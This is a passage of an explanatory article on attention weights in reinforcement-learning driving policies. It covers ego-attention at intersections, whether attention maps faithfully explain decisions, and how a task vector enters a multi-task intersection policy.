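# Attention weights in multi-task reinforcement learning policies for driving: what they show about the inputs an agent uses

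## What is an attention weight in a driving policy?

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes for one of its inputs. It sets that input's share in the next stage of the computation. In a policy that drives a simulated car, every nearby vehicle, and sometimes every piece of road, gets a weight before the policy chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The weights are easy to extract and draw over a picture of the traffic, so researchers often present them as a record of what the agent looked at. It is harder to tell how much they show about the inputs the agent uses, especially in a multi-task policy, one that carries out several manoeuvres such as turning left, going straight and turning right.

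### A driving task as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding what it does, without showing it the correct action. In a typical case, from *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (Leurent and Mercat, 2019), a simulated car called the ego vehicle has to cross a four-way intersection in traffic of up to 15 vehicles. At each step the agent, the program that drives the car, receives an observation (a description of the scene) and picks one of three actions: slower, no change or faster. A separate controller steers. The agent then receives a reward of 1 if the car is at maximum speed, 0 if it is not, and −5 if it has collided.

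The policy is the function that maps the observation to an action. Here it rests on a neural network with about 34,000 adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers so as to increase the total reward that follows each action. Later rewards count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the quantity to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision 12 steps from now still counts at 89 per cent of its full penalty, and so it weighs against accelerating at this moment.

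Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, pose a similar problem with five vehicles, nine possible accelerations and a smoother reward. Their agent loses points for departing from a speed of 5 metres per second and for being close to other vehicles. By their formula, it loses 6 points per step for standing still, about the same for being 4 metres from another car, and about 25 for being 2 metres away. The reward scores how the agent drives and does not specify how the network should choose its actions. The same is true of Leurent and Mercat's reward, although their network does contain an attention layer. No term in their reward favours a weight on one vehicle over a weight on another, so training shapes the weights only through their effect on the driving.

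Leurent and Mercat's network estimates the discounted reward that would follow each of the three actions, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Many other driving policies use two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates are used to train the actor. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes a common form of the update. Suppose the critic values the present scene at 5, the agent accelerates and receives a reward of 1, and the critic values the new scene at 6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the step was worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is 1.4 more than expected, so training makes accelerating more likely in similar scenes.

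The critic is not used for driving after training, so anyone interpreting attention weights needs to know whether the attention layer is in the actor or the critic. In *Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) put attention only in the actor, so their weights at least belong to the network that picks the action.

### A list of vehicles in place of an image

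An attention weight can only apply to something that the observation contains. Many driving policies take camera images. One that Delavari and colleagues describe receives a greyscale front view of 192 by 256 pixels. That is more than 49,000 numbers, and no single number represents a vehicle. The network has to work out from patterns of brightness that there is a car ahead, how far away it is and which way it is going. Other policies receive an overhead drawing of the scene, with lanes and vehicles in different colours. This makes the layout clearer, but the input is still a grid of pixels.

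Leurent and Mercat give their attention network a list. Each vehicle has one entry of six numbers:

(x, y, vₓ, v_y, cos ψ, sin ψ)

The first two values are the vehicle's position, the next two are its velocity along each axis, and the last two are the cosine and sine of its heading ψ, which avoid the jump from 359 degrees to 0. Fifteen vehicles therefore require 90 numbers. The simulator supplies exact values, whereas a real car would need a perception system to produce them, with some errors. The list makes the policy easier to interpret because each entry represents one vehicle, so a weight on an entry is a weight on that vehicle. With an image, someone would have to decide whether a bright patch covers the vehicle or its shadow.

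Liu and colleagues also limit the list to the five nearest vehicles, and only those within 75 metres and no more than 5 metres behind the ego vehicle. A sixth car is not in the list, so it has no weight. On a map of the weights, it would look the same as a listed car with a weight near zero.

Each unit of input to an attention layer is called a token, and a token can represent things other than vehicles. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies that take in 280 tokens at every step: 5 for the ego vehicle at successive moments, 40 for the eight nearest road users over the same moments, 200 for points of road geometry, 25 for traffic lights and 10 for waypoints of the planned route.

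### From scores to weights

The usual computation is scaled dot-product attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined for machine translation. In a driving policy it runs as follows. A small network, the same for every vehicle, first turns each entry of the list into a longer vector. From the ego vehicle's vector the layer computes a query, q. From the vector of every vehicle, the ego vehicle included, it computes a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ. All three come from transformations whose settings the network learned in training. (Layers in which the ego vehicle alone issues a query go by the name of ego-attention.)

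The layer then compares the query with each key by taking their dot product: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is large when the vectors point the same way and have large entries. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key, gives the scaled score:

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d_k

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

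aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Every weight is then positive, and together they sum to 1. Finally the layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

This output goes on to the later layers that produce the action.

The names suggest a database search, and *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes the query as a question put to the inputs. This description helps explain the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that a trained driving policy contains anything like the question "which car might hit me?"

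For example, a scene might contain the ego vehicle and two other cars, A and B, with scaled scores of 0, 2 and 1 respectively.

| Token | Scaled score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight if car B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.119 |
| Car A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.881 |
| Car B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | – |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and 7.389 divided by 11.107 is 0.665. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 10, 12 and 11 would give the same three weights. Raising a token's score by one point multiplies its weight relative to the others by 2.718.

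The last column of the table shows that if car B leaves the scene, car A's weight rises from 0.665 to 0.881, although car A's score is still 2. Each weight is a share of a fixed total, so it can grow just because another token is gone, which is easy to miss on a map. A weight also means little without the number of tokens. An even split gives each token 0.333 with three tokens, but less than 0.004 with the 280 tokens used by Benabdelouahad and colleagues. The weights sum to 1 even on an empty road, so they cannot show that nothing in the scene matters.

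The division by √d_k affects how sharp the weights are. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the entries of query and key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so longer keys produce larger scores. Leurent and Mercat use keys of 32 entries, and √32 is about 5.66, so the scaled scores of 0, 2 and 1 come from dot products of 0, 11.3 and 5.66. If the layer had applied softmax to those directly, car A would have received 0.997, car B 0.003 and the ego vehicle almost nothing. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that training would then stall. A softmax weight a responds to its own score at a rate of a(1 − a), which is 0.22 at a weight of 0.665 but only 0.003 at 0.997, and a network that learns by small corrections gets almost no signal from a weight that barely changes. Whether an attention map looks focused or diffuse therefore depends partly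 on the scale of the scores, which the designer can influence.

Most attention layers run several of these computations in parallel. Each computation, called a head, has its own queries, keys and values, and a further learned transformation combines the heads' outputs. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, and Leurent and Mercat used two. A vehicle therefore has one weight per head at each moment, so "the weight of car A" is ambiguous without a choice of head or a rule for merging the weights. Benabdelouahad and colleagues average the weights over all heads, and also over the 16 queries that their layer uses in place of a single one. The averaged weights still sum to 1, but averaging hides differences between heads. For example, a car with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in two heads has the same average as a car with 0.5 in both.

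### Three meanings of "the agent looks at car A"

Brauwers and Frasincar give the common reading of attention weights when they call each one "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". Since car A has a weight of 0.665, it is natural to say that the agent looks at car A, but this can mean at least three things.

The statement that a driving policy "attends to" car A can mean that car A has a high attention weight. This is a fact about one intermediate step in the network, and anyone who has the network and the observation can compute it. The evidence is the weight, reported with its layer and head and any averaging used.

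It can mean that the action depends on car A, so that the policy would have done something different if car A had been absent or somewhere else. The weight alone can't show this, because it leaves out what the value vector contains and what the later layers do with it. A heavily weighted input can therefore have little effect. For example, a policy that slows down before every intersection, whatever the traffic, may well put 0.665 on car A while it brakes, but it would have braked on an empty road too. An input with a smaller weight can also determine the action. When there are only three actions to choose from, a small change in the output can change which one is chosen, so car B, at 0.245, may be the car whose absence would turn braking into accelerating. Testing whether the action depends on a car takes an experiment that changes the input and records the action. Such an experiment needs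 care because the weights are shares of a fixed total. Deleting car A from the example raises car B's weight from 0.245 to 0.731, so the experiment changes how the policy treats both cars.

It can also mean that the agent acted for a reason concerning car A, for instance that it braked because car A was about to cross its path. Showing that the action depends on car A does not establish this. If one policy brakes for any vehicle within 20 metres and another brakes only when the two paths will meet, deleting car A may stop both from braking. An experimenter could tell them apart by leaving car A at the same distance and turning it away from the crossing. Several such tests would show which properties of car A the action responds to. Whether responding to those properties amounts to acting for a reason is a further question, and no measurement of weights bears on it directly.

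Authors switch between these meanings, sometimes without noticing. Liu and colleagues write that their attention module can improve the interpretability of the policy's decision-making, and they illustrate this with two pictures in which colour marks the weights. In one, the ego vehicle is not interacting with any other vehicle and the weight is on itself. In the other, the weight is on a car it is meeting. The pictures show where the weight was in two scenes, but a claim about decision-making also needs evidence that the action depended on those vehicles. Benabdelouahad and colleagues are more cautious. They write that the reward changes "what the agent looks at", but they also state that they are studying how the network represents the scene and make no claim that attention explains its decisions.

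### Faithful and plausible explanations

Research on language models distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For an attention map, the relevant part of faithfulness is whether the map correctly shows what the action depended on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise defines a plausible explanation as a convincing one, whether or not it is faithful or the model was right.

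Plausibility and faithfulness are unusually easy to confuse in driving, because nearly every reader knows where a careful driver would look. A map with its weight on the oncoming car seems right at once because it matches the reader's idea of good driving, but that match doesn't show how the policy computes its actions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation fits the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An unfaithful map may even be more dangerous when it looks sensible, because an engineer who would investigate weight on a stray road sign may approve the policy after seeing weight on the oncoming car.

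Jacovi and Goldberg argue that attention does not escape the problem just because its weights are a working part of the network, unlike an explanation that another program composes afterwards. They seem right. The layer did multiply car A's value by 0.665, but the heat-map is usually captioned as showing that car A mattered most to the action, which is a further claim. They treat such a heat-map as a claim about which inputs were relevant, to be tested like any other, for example by erasing the inputs it marks as important and checking whether the output changes.

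No such test observes the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts on different models and tasks. Hardly any method could be strictly faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation only approximates what the model does and so loses information, so a critic can nearly always find a case where the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. They therefore propose asking how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model and range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. By this standard, an attention map can be a fair guide to a driving policy's action when one car is approaching an empty crossing but a poor guide in dense traffic, even though the same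 network produced both maps.

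## How does attention work in a policy trained for one driving task?

In 2019, the two most common ways of describing traffic to a driving policy were a list of vehicles and an overhead grid. Leurent and Mercat designed their attention network that year to avoid a weakness of each. They trained it only on left turns because a left turn crosses the most other paths and has the lowest priority. Using a single task also makes the weights easier to interpret, because the goal never changes and any change in a weight must come from the traffic or the ego vehicle's movement.

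### The ego-attention network

An encoder first turns each vehicle's entry in the list into a vector of 64 numbers. The entry holds the six numbers for position, velocity and heading, plus a seventh that marks whether the line contains a vehicle. All vehicles share one encoder, so the line a vehicle occupies doesn't affect its vector.

The next layer is ego-attention, which uses a single query from the ego vehicle, so each head computes only 15 weights for 15 vehicles. In the original attention design for machine translation, every token has a query, so a head would compute 15 × 15 = 225 weights. With only the ego vehicle's query, the layer never compares two other cars with each other. If car A is about to block car B, no weight can represent this, and the later layers receive only a blend of the two cars.

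A linear layer combines the outputs of the two heads, and the network adds the result to the ego vehicle's encoded vector:

z = e₀ + W[o₁, o₂]

Here e₀ is the ego vehicle's encoded vector, o₁ and o₂ are the outputs of the two heads, and W is a learned matrix. A decoder with two more layers of 64 units turns z into the reward estimates for the three actions.

Because of the addition, the ego vehicle's own state reaches the decoder without passing through any attention weight, so the policy may still use the vehicle's speed even when its weight is low. Information about the other cars can reach the decoder only through o₁ and o₂. A car with a weight near zero in both heads can hardly affect the action, unless its value vector is unusually large. In this network, a very low weight on another car is therefore fairly good evidence that the car had little influence. A high weight is weaker evidence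 that the car had a large influence.

### Why the order of the vehicles matters

The same traffic, with 14 other vehicles, can be listed in 14! (about 87 billion) different orders. A fully connected network treats these orders as different inputs because it has separate adjustable numbers for each line of the list. Suppose one of its units multiplies the distance in the first line by 3 and the distance in the second line by 1, and adds the results. Two cars at 10 and 40 metres give 3 × 10 + 40 = 70. If they swap lines, the result is 3 × 40 + 10 = 130, although nothing on the road has changed.

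The network can learn to give the same answer in both cases, but only from examples. Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in the documentation for HighwayEnv, the simulator Leurent and Mercat used, gives this as a possible reason that plain networks tend to learn reasonable but sub-optimal policies. Sorting the list helps only partly, because two cars swap lines whenever their ranking changes. HighwayEnv's current code sorts the vehicles by default, with shuffling as an option. The 2019 paper does not state which order its list used.

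Ego-attention removes the problem by construction. Each car's score and value depend on its own entry and on the ego vehicle's query, and the layer then adds up the weighted values. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle, car A and car B had weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. If one entry of their value vectors is 1, 4 and 2 respectively, the output for that entry is

0.090 × 1 + 0.665 × 4 + 0.245 × 2 = 3.24

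Listing car B before car A gives the same three products in another order, so the sum is still 3.24. Only the ego vehicle needs a known place in the list, because the network computes the query from its data. The sum also works for any number of vehicles, whereas the plain network needs a fixed number of lines, with zeros in the unused ones.

A grid also avoids the ordering problem, since a car's position on the road determines its position in the input. But a grid must be large to be accurate. Leurent and Mercat used a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each 2 metres wide, with seven numbers per cell. It takes 7,168 numbers to cover a square 64 metres wide, compared with 105 for a list of 15 vehicles, and still places a car only to within 2 metres. Halving the width of the cells would quadruple the size of the input.

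Attention is not the only way to make a network indifferent to order. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, used an architecture called Deep Sets, which passes every vehicle xⱼ through the same small network φ, adds up the results with equal weight, and passes the sum through a second network ρ:

ρ(Σⱼ φ(xⱼ))

The order of the vehicles can't affect this sum either, and there are no attention weights to plot. Huegle and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives for deciding when to change lanes on a simulated three-lane highway. They trained each method ten times on the same 500,000 recorded steps. The scores below are mean returns on roads with 30 and 90 vehicles.

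| How the network receives the traffic | 30 vehicles | 90 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 215.5 | 126.7 |
| Grid, with a convolutional network | 203.2 | 123.9 |
| Fixed slots, such as "next car ahead, left lane" | 201.6 | 121.2 |
| Set2Set, a recurrent network with attention | 165.0 | 110.0 |

Set2Set, the attention method, came last, but that is weak evidence about ego-attention because Set2Set depends on a recurrent network, a type that Huegle and colleagues describe as difficult to train. Deep Sets came first, which is more relevant because it shows that a driving policy can gain from order invariance without weighting any vehicle. The fixed slots did almost as well as the grid, which fits the idea that a list causes trouble mainly when its rows have no stable meaning.

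### The intersection experiment

Leurent and Mercat compared three networks: a fully connected network that received the list, a convolutional network that received the grid, and the ego-attention network. The networks had about 30,000, 32,000 and 34,000 adjustable numbers respectively, so size is unlikely to explain a difference in their performance. All three learned by the same deep Q-network (DQN) method, which adjusts each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next scene. Each training run lasted 4,000 episodes, and Leurent and Mercat repeated it with 120 random seeds, the starting numbers that determine chance events such as a network's initial settings.

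The other vehicles start with random positions, speeds and destinations. Each one predicts where its neighbours will be over the next three seconds, assuming they keep their velocity. When two vehicles are predicted to collide, the one without priority brakes until they no longer are.

The network with the plain list learned to accelerate for the immediate reward and crashed often. The grid network learned to brake at the intersection, but it waited until the crossing was completely clear before moving, an excess of caution that roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The ego-attention policy also slowed down at the intersection, but it drove through gaps ahead of cars that were far away or slow. It earned clearly more reward than the other two. The rewards are averages over 120 runs, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference.

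These results don't show that the attention weights produced the gain. The ego-attention network also differs from the plain network in whether the order of the cars affects its output and in how it handles a varying number of cars, and from the grid network in the accuracy of its input. Testing a network like Deep Sets on the same intersection would have helped to separate these causes, but the comparison did not include one.

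Leurent and Mercat also trained one policy on a road with priority and another on a road without it, then started both from the same scene. The policy from the priority road drove more aggressively, and the other yielded. The reward does not include a term for right of way, so the policies must have learned the difference from how other cars responded to them. This evidence comes from behaviour alone, without any attention maps.

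### What the intersection maps show

The maps draw a line from the ego vehicle to every other vehicle, with width proportional to the attention weight and a different colour for each head. In the published scenes, one head attends to vehicles coming from the left and the other to those in front and on the right. Both give high weight to cars likely to collide with the ego vehicle and little to cars that are far away or on harmless paths. The attention weight on a car tends to grow as it approaches.

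One sequence shows a complete left turn. At first, one attention head puts its weight on a car from the left and the other on a car in front. When the car from the left has passed, the first head immediately switches to the next car from that side. When the car in front has passed, the second head's weight moves to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle waits for one last car from the left, then drives on with the attention weight on itself.

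The most informative pair of pictures shows an approaching car whose destination is unclear at first. The ego vehicle has stopped, and the attention weight is on this car. When the car's heading changes, showing that it is turning right and out of the way, the weight drops and the ego vehicle immediately starts to accelerate. The car was still close when its weight fell, so the policy does not weight cars by distance alone.

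The ego vehicle may have accelerated because the decoder responded to the smaller weight, to a change in the other car's value vector, or to both. The network computes that car's key and value from the same entry, so a new heading changes both, and the pictures can't separate their effects. They do suggest that the policy responds to heading as well as position, which would be useful to test in an experiment.

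The pictures may also be atypical, because Leurent and Mercat chose which moments to display and don't report how often the weights behaved this way. The reward doesn't assign the left to one head and the right to the other, so the heads in another of the 120 trained networks may have specialized differently or not at all. Leurent and Mercat report similar results for separate policies that turn right or drive straight on, and suggest adding the destination to the input for a policy that handles all three maneuvers.

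### Lane changes on a highway

Five years later, *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Wan, Li and Kusari, 2024) used the same kind of layer in a policy for a straight three-lane highway. The policy's inputs describe the ego vehicle and six neighbours: the cars ahead and behind in the left lane, the right lane and the ego vehicle's own lane. It controls throttle and steering directly. The analysis covers many lane changes, whereas the 2019 maps covered a few chosen scenes.

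The researchers first trained a fully connected network without attention, and used imitation learning to train the attention network on that network's recorded observations and actions. They then continued training the attention network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far one update can change the policy. PPO divides the probability of an action under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once that ratio passes a set limit, for instance 1.2 for an action that turned out well, raising it further brings no benefit in the update.

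The first stage of training makes the weights harder to interpret. The attention network first learned to copy the driving of a network without attention weights, so some of its behaviour is inherited. It also learned to copy that network's estimates of future reward, which suggests that both the critic and the actor use the attention layer. If so, a high weight on a car could reflect the car's use in predicting reward, even if the car had little effect on steering.

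Wan and colleagues trained policies with one, two and four attention heads over 3 million steps, and the two-head policy earned the most reward. They tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. The attention policies generally spent more of their time less than one second from a collision than the plain network, which also had the highest minimum time to collision. The two-head policy travelled farthest without a crash. The researchers found that attention made the driving riskier without substantially improving it. They argue for it because it makes the policy easier to interpret, so the value of their design depends on whether that interpretation is right.

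They report that the weights in one head encode the positions of the neighbouring vehicles and that the other head attends only to the leader, the car ahead. They then plot the weight on the leader in the target lane, which the ego vehicle is about to enter, against its distance over the ten seconds before each lane change. There are four plots, one for each combination of starting lane and direction. The weight was higher when the leader was closer, and it also varied more at short range. They show this relationship as histograms without a correlation coefficient, and its steepness differs considerably between the four cases.

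In a trace of one lane change from the right lane to the middle, the weight on the leader in the middle lane rises in both heads as the manoeuvre approaches and peaks during the change. The weight on the leader in the right lane falls. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a head that tracks only "the leader", unless that means whichever car the ego vehicle is about to follow.

Wan and colleagues consider this pattern reasonable because a closer car brings a higher risk of collision. They had written beforehand that a policy should attend to the closest vehicles and to any vehicle in conflict with its path. Attention weights that match this expectation make the explanation plausible but do not show that it is faithful. A term in the reward also falls when the ego vehicle is closer than a safe distance to the car ahead, so training would encourage a policy to respond to distance whether or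 not its attention weights reflected it.

### Causal discovery on the recorded weights

Wan and colleagues recognise that correlations of this kind do not establish why the policy acts as it does. They therefore apply Iterative Causal Discovery, a statistical method that tries to infer from recorded data which variables influence which others. From the matrix A of recorded attention weights they compute K = AAᵀ and then a correlation for every pair of vehicles i and j:

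ρᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ / √(Kᵢᵢ Kⱼⱼ)

The method next tests whether two vehicles are still correlated after controlling for the other vehicles, and removes the link between them if they are not. In the resulting graph, an arrowhead marks an influence whose direction can be determined from the data, and a circle marks an end of a link that remains undetermined.

For lane changes to the left, the graphs connect the ego vehicle with the cars ahead and behind in the left lane. For changes to the right, they connect it mainly with the car ahead in the right lane. The graphs also contain links between other vehicles, which Wan and colleagues call spurious. A second version of the method uses three moments: five seconds before the lane change, the change itself and five seconds after. In this version, the main influences on the ego vehicle are the two cars in the target lane at the moment of the change. The researchers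 conclude that the ego vehicle's action depends causally on those cars.

That conclusion goes beyond the data. As described, the tests use attention weights and do not include steering or throttle. The "ego vehicle" in such a graph is the attention weight from the ego vehicle's query to its own token. An arrow towards it would mean, at most, that the weight on another car influences this weight.

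Because the weights are shares of a fixed total, they can also produce links of their own. If only one car's score falls, the other six weights all rise together, although the vehicles have nothing to do with one another. The method does allow for hidden common causes, which is a real advantage over plain correlation. It still relies on assumptions, among them that any independence in the data reflects the causal structure and is not a coincidence. (Statisticians call this assumption faithfulness, but it has no connection with faithful explanations.)

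Even a perfect analysis of recorded data would differ from an intervention on the policy. Suppose a policy moves left whenever the car ahead is slow, regardless of any car behind it in the left lane (the left follower). In the recordings, the attention weight on the left follower may still rise before every lane change, because the ego vehicle is drifting towards that lane. A graph built from the recordings could then link the weight to the lane changes. An experimenter could test whether the left follower affects the steering by deleting it from a recorded moment and comparing the policy's steering with and without it. Since the policy is a computer program, such tests are easy to run, and there is little need to infer its dependencies from recordings alone.

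### Nearness as a rival account of the maps

A simple rule might produce much the same attention maps as the intersection policy. The rule would extend each car's path for three seconds at its current velocity and put the weight on the nearest car whose path crosses the ego vehicle's. The weight would then grow as a car approached, move to another car once it had passed, and drop when its heading showed that it was turning away. Leurent and Mercat show these same patterns. The other cars in their simulator use almost the same rule to decide when to brake, so learning something close to it would probably have helped the policy.

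The maps would still be accurate if the policy had learned this rule, so they can't show whether it applies a simple geometric rule or estimates the intentions of other drivers. The highway plots are even less informative because the leader in the target lane is usually both near and relevant. A weight that rises as the leader gets closer therefore also fits a rule based only on distance.

Later work tested the distance rule. *PlanT* (2022) describes a driving planner trained by imitation learning, together with an expert driving program that can drive while seeing only one other vehicle. When that vehicle was always the closest one, the expert reached a relative driving score of 29.13. When it was the vehicle with the most attention in the planner, summed over all layers and heads, the score was 96.82. Attention was therefore a much better guide than distance to which vehicle the expert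 needed to see, at least in that planner. It sometimes failed as a distance rule would, with the highest weight on a car close behind and too little on the relevant car. The test did not include a baseline for the nearest car on a conflicting path, so it does not rule out that stronger alternative. It also measures whether the chosen vehicle is useful to the expert, not whether the planner's own action depended on it. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) takes up that question for the successor, PlanT 2.0. It describes a raw weight as the relative contribution of one input token to one output token within a single head and layer.

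For reinforcement learning, Benabdelouahad and colleagues measured attention over 50 recorded traffic scenarios instead of relying on selected frames. They defined collision risk as 0 when the shortest time to collision is three seconds or more, rising to 1 at impact. In the 31 scenarios where risk varied enough to measure, the rank correlation between risk and total attention on other road users averaged +0.29, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.44. Allowing for the number of road users nearby barely changed the relationship, but in five scenarios attention on other road users fell as risk rose.

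This is better evidence than a set of pictures, and it shows a weaker and less regular link than they suggest. But it doesn't separate risk from nearness. Time to collision is the remaining gap divided by the closing speed, so at a given closing speed the nearer car is always the riskier one. A stricter test would compare a car 10 metres away closing at 5 metres per second with one 30 metres away closing at 15. Both are two seconds from a collision, so a policy that tracks risk should give them equal weight, while one that tracks distance should give more to the nearer car. The measure also adds up the attention on all road users, so it can't show whether the weight was on the car that caused the risk.

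A fixed rule can also choose which vehicles a policy observes. In *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control*, Bin Mohaya and Seiler (2026) let each vehicle at a highway merge observe only the car in front and the car approaching on the other road. They call this spatial attention, but the designers chose the two cars, and the learned weights apply only to those cars' last ten time steps. The trained policy had fewer collisions and higher speeds than a standard driving model in the same simulator. This result shows that a policy can merge competently without learning to choose between vehicles, though it does not show what any ego-attention network computes.

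Some designers already treat attention weights as a measure of importance. Liu, Hang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Decision-Making for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections*, use ego-attention in four connected vehicles that cross a junction without traffic lights. A neighbour within 40 metres counts as an interaction partner if its weight exceeds a threshold, up to a limit of five neighbours. The threshold is 0.5 in the text but 0.05 in a table. Only 0.05 is consistent with a limit of five, because the weights sum to 1 and no more than one can exceed 0.5. The system ranks vehicles by weight to decide which has priority, and a safety module uses the ranking when it checks for conflicts and corrects actions. In the mixed traffic simulations, the complete system earned more reward than the same learning method with attention alone. However, Liu, Hang and colleagues did not compare it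 with a version that ranks vehicles by distance or time to collision, so the improvement may come from adding a safety module rather than from ranking by attention.

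## How is attention added to a policy that handles several manoeuvres?

Leurent and Mercat suggested adding the destination to the input. Three years later, Liu and colleagues trained a single policy to turn left, go straight or turn right at an intersection without traffic lights. Its input includes a task vector, four numbers that encode which manoeuvre to perform.

An attention map is harder to interpret when the policy handles several manoeuvres, because the same car can matter a great deal for one and very little for another. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, count the points where the ego vehicle could collide with one other vehicle at a single-lane intersection. A vehicle from the opposite side creates two such points if the ego vehicle turns left, but only one if it goes straight or turns right. A reader might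 therefore expect an oncoming car to have a higher weight before a left turn. Where the task vector enters the network determines whether the weight can differ in this way.

### What the policy receives and controls

Liu and colleagues did most of their experiments in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The ego vehicle approaches from the west on a four-lane road that crosses a two-lane road. At each step the policy receives 33 numbers:

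| Part of the state | Contents | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | Speed, and a three-number code for its lane | 4 |
| Five other vehicles | Speed, position (x, y), cosine and sine of heading | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Task vector | The manoeuvre to carry out | 4 |

The positions and headings of the other vehicles are relative to the ego vehicle. The task vector is [1, 0, 0, 1] for a left turn, [0, 1, 0, 1] for going straight and [0, 0, 1, 1] for a right turn. Its last entry is always 1, so it does not distinguish the manoeuvres. It is useful only in the critic.

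Liu and colleagues assume that the car follows its planned route perfectly, so the policy's actor sets only a target speed, between 0 and 9 metres per second. The actor has two outputs, a⁺ and a⁻, and the program rescales their difference to a speed. In their experiments, two outputs made training faster and more stable than one. Since the route is fixed, the task vector can affect only the car's speed, for instance whether it waits for an oncoming car or drives on.

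### A reward and a critic with four parts

The multi-task part of the design comes from a deep Q-network that Kai, Wang and colleagues published in 2020. Earlier work treated each intersection task as a separate learning problem. In *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections* (2017), for example, a deep Q-network decided only whether to wait or go. Kai and colleagues trained one network on all three manoeuvres by splitting the problem into a sub-task for each manoeuvre and a common sub-task that rewards getting through the intersection quickly.

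The reward is therefore a vector with four entries:

r = [r_left, r_straight, r_right, r_common]

In Liu and colleagues' version, the entry for the current manoeuvre is +30 on success and −650 after a collision, and the entries for the other two manoeuvres are 0. The common entry is −0.15 at each step in the first half of the time allowed, −0.3 at each step in the second half, and −50 if time runs out.

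These rewards and penalties strongly encourage caution. Ignoring the discount factor and the time penalty, an attempt with collision probability p has an expected reward of 30(1 − p) − 650p, which is positive only if p is below 30/680, or about 4.4 per cent. If the agent acts at every 0.1-second step of the simulation, waiting for one second in the first half of an episode lowers the expected reward by 1.5, as much as an increase of about 0.2 percentage points in the probability of a collision.

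The critic also has four outputs, one for each entry of the reward. To get a single estimate for an action a in state s, the program multiplies each output by the matching entry of the task vector g and adds the results:

Q(s, a, g) = gᵀ Critic(s, a, g)

Suppose the task is a left turn and the critic's outputs for some target speed are −40, 12, 20 and −6. The estimate is

1 × (−40) + 0 × 12 + 0 × 20 + 1 × (−6) = −46

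The values 12 and 20 belong to the other manoeuvres, so they don't affect Q. Training on a left turn therefore doesn't correct them directly, but it can still change them indirectly because all four outputs rely on the same earlier layers. Liu and colleagues write that the filter helps the critic converge and stops the model from favouring one task. They did not test a version with an ordinary single-valued critic, so they did not measure how much the filter helps.

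Liu and colleagues replaced the deep Q-network with TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method. A deep Q-network estimates a value for every action on a fixed list, but they wanted a continuous target speed because their safety layer makes small corrections to the action. In TD3, the actor proposes an action, and training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate of that action's value. TD3 keeps two critics and learns from the lower of their estimates to reduce overestimation.

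In 1,000 test episodes, the new policy completed 97.1 per cent of left turns in an average of 9.40 seconds, while the multi-task deep Q-network completed 96.9 per cent in 12.37 seconds. On right turns, the new policy succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time and the Q-network 96.3 per cent. The two systems differ in learning method, action space and whether they have attention and a safety layer, so the comparison cannot show what attention contributed. Right turns are also a weak test, since even a random policy completed 91.2 per cent of them, compared with 52.4 per cent of left turns. The random policy did so well on right turns because the other vehicles usually gave way.

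### Where the task enters the actor

The actor contains an ego-attention layer like Leurent and Mercat's. Liu and colleagues describe a vehicle encoder with two layers of 64 units and a separate task encoder with one layer. The attention layer computes the query from the ego vehicle's embedding (the output of its encoder), and the keys and values from the vehicles' embeddings. The ego vehicle's part of the state contains its speed and lane, but not the task.

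On this description, the task vector doesn't reach the query, the keys or the values. The program computes the weights from the vehicles alone, and the task encoding presumably joins the attention output in the decoder, the last part of the actor:

weights = softmax(q_ego · kᵢ / √d_k)

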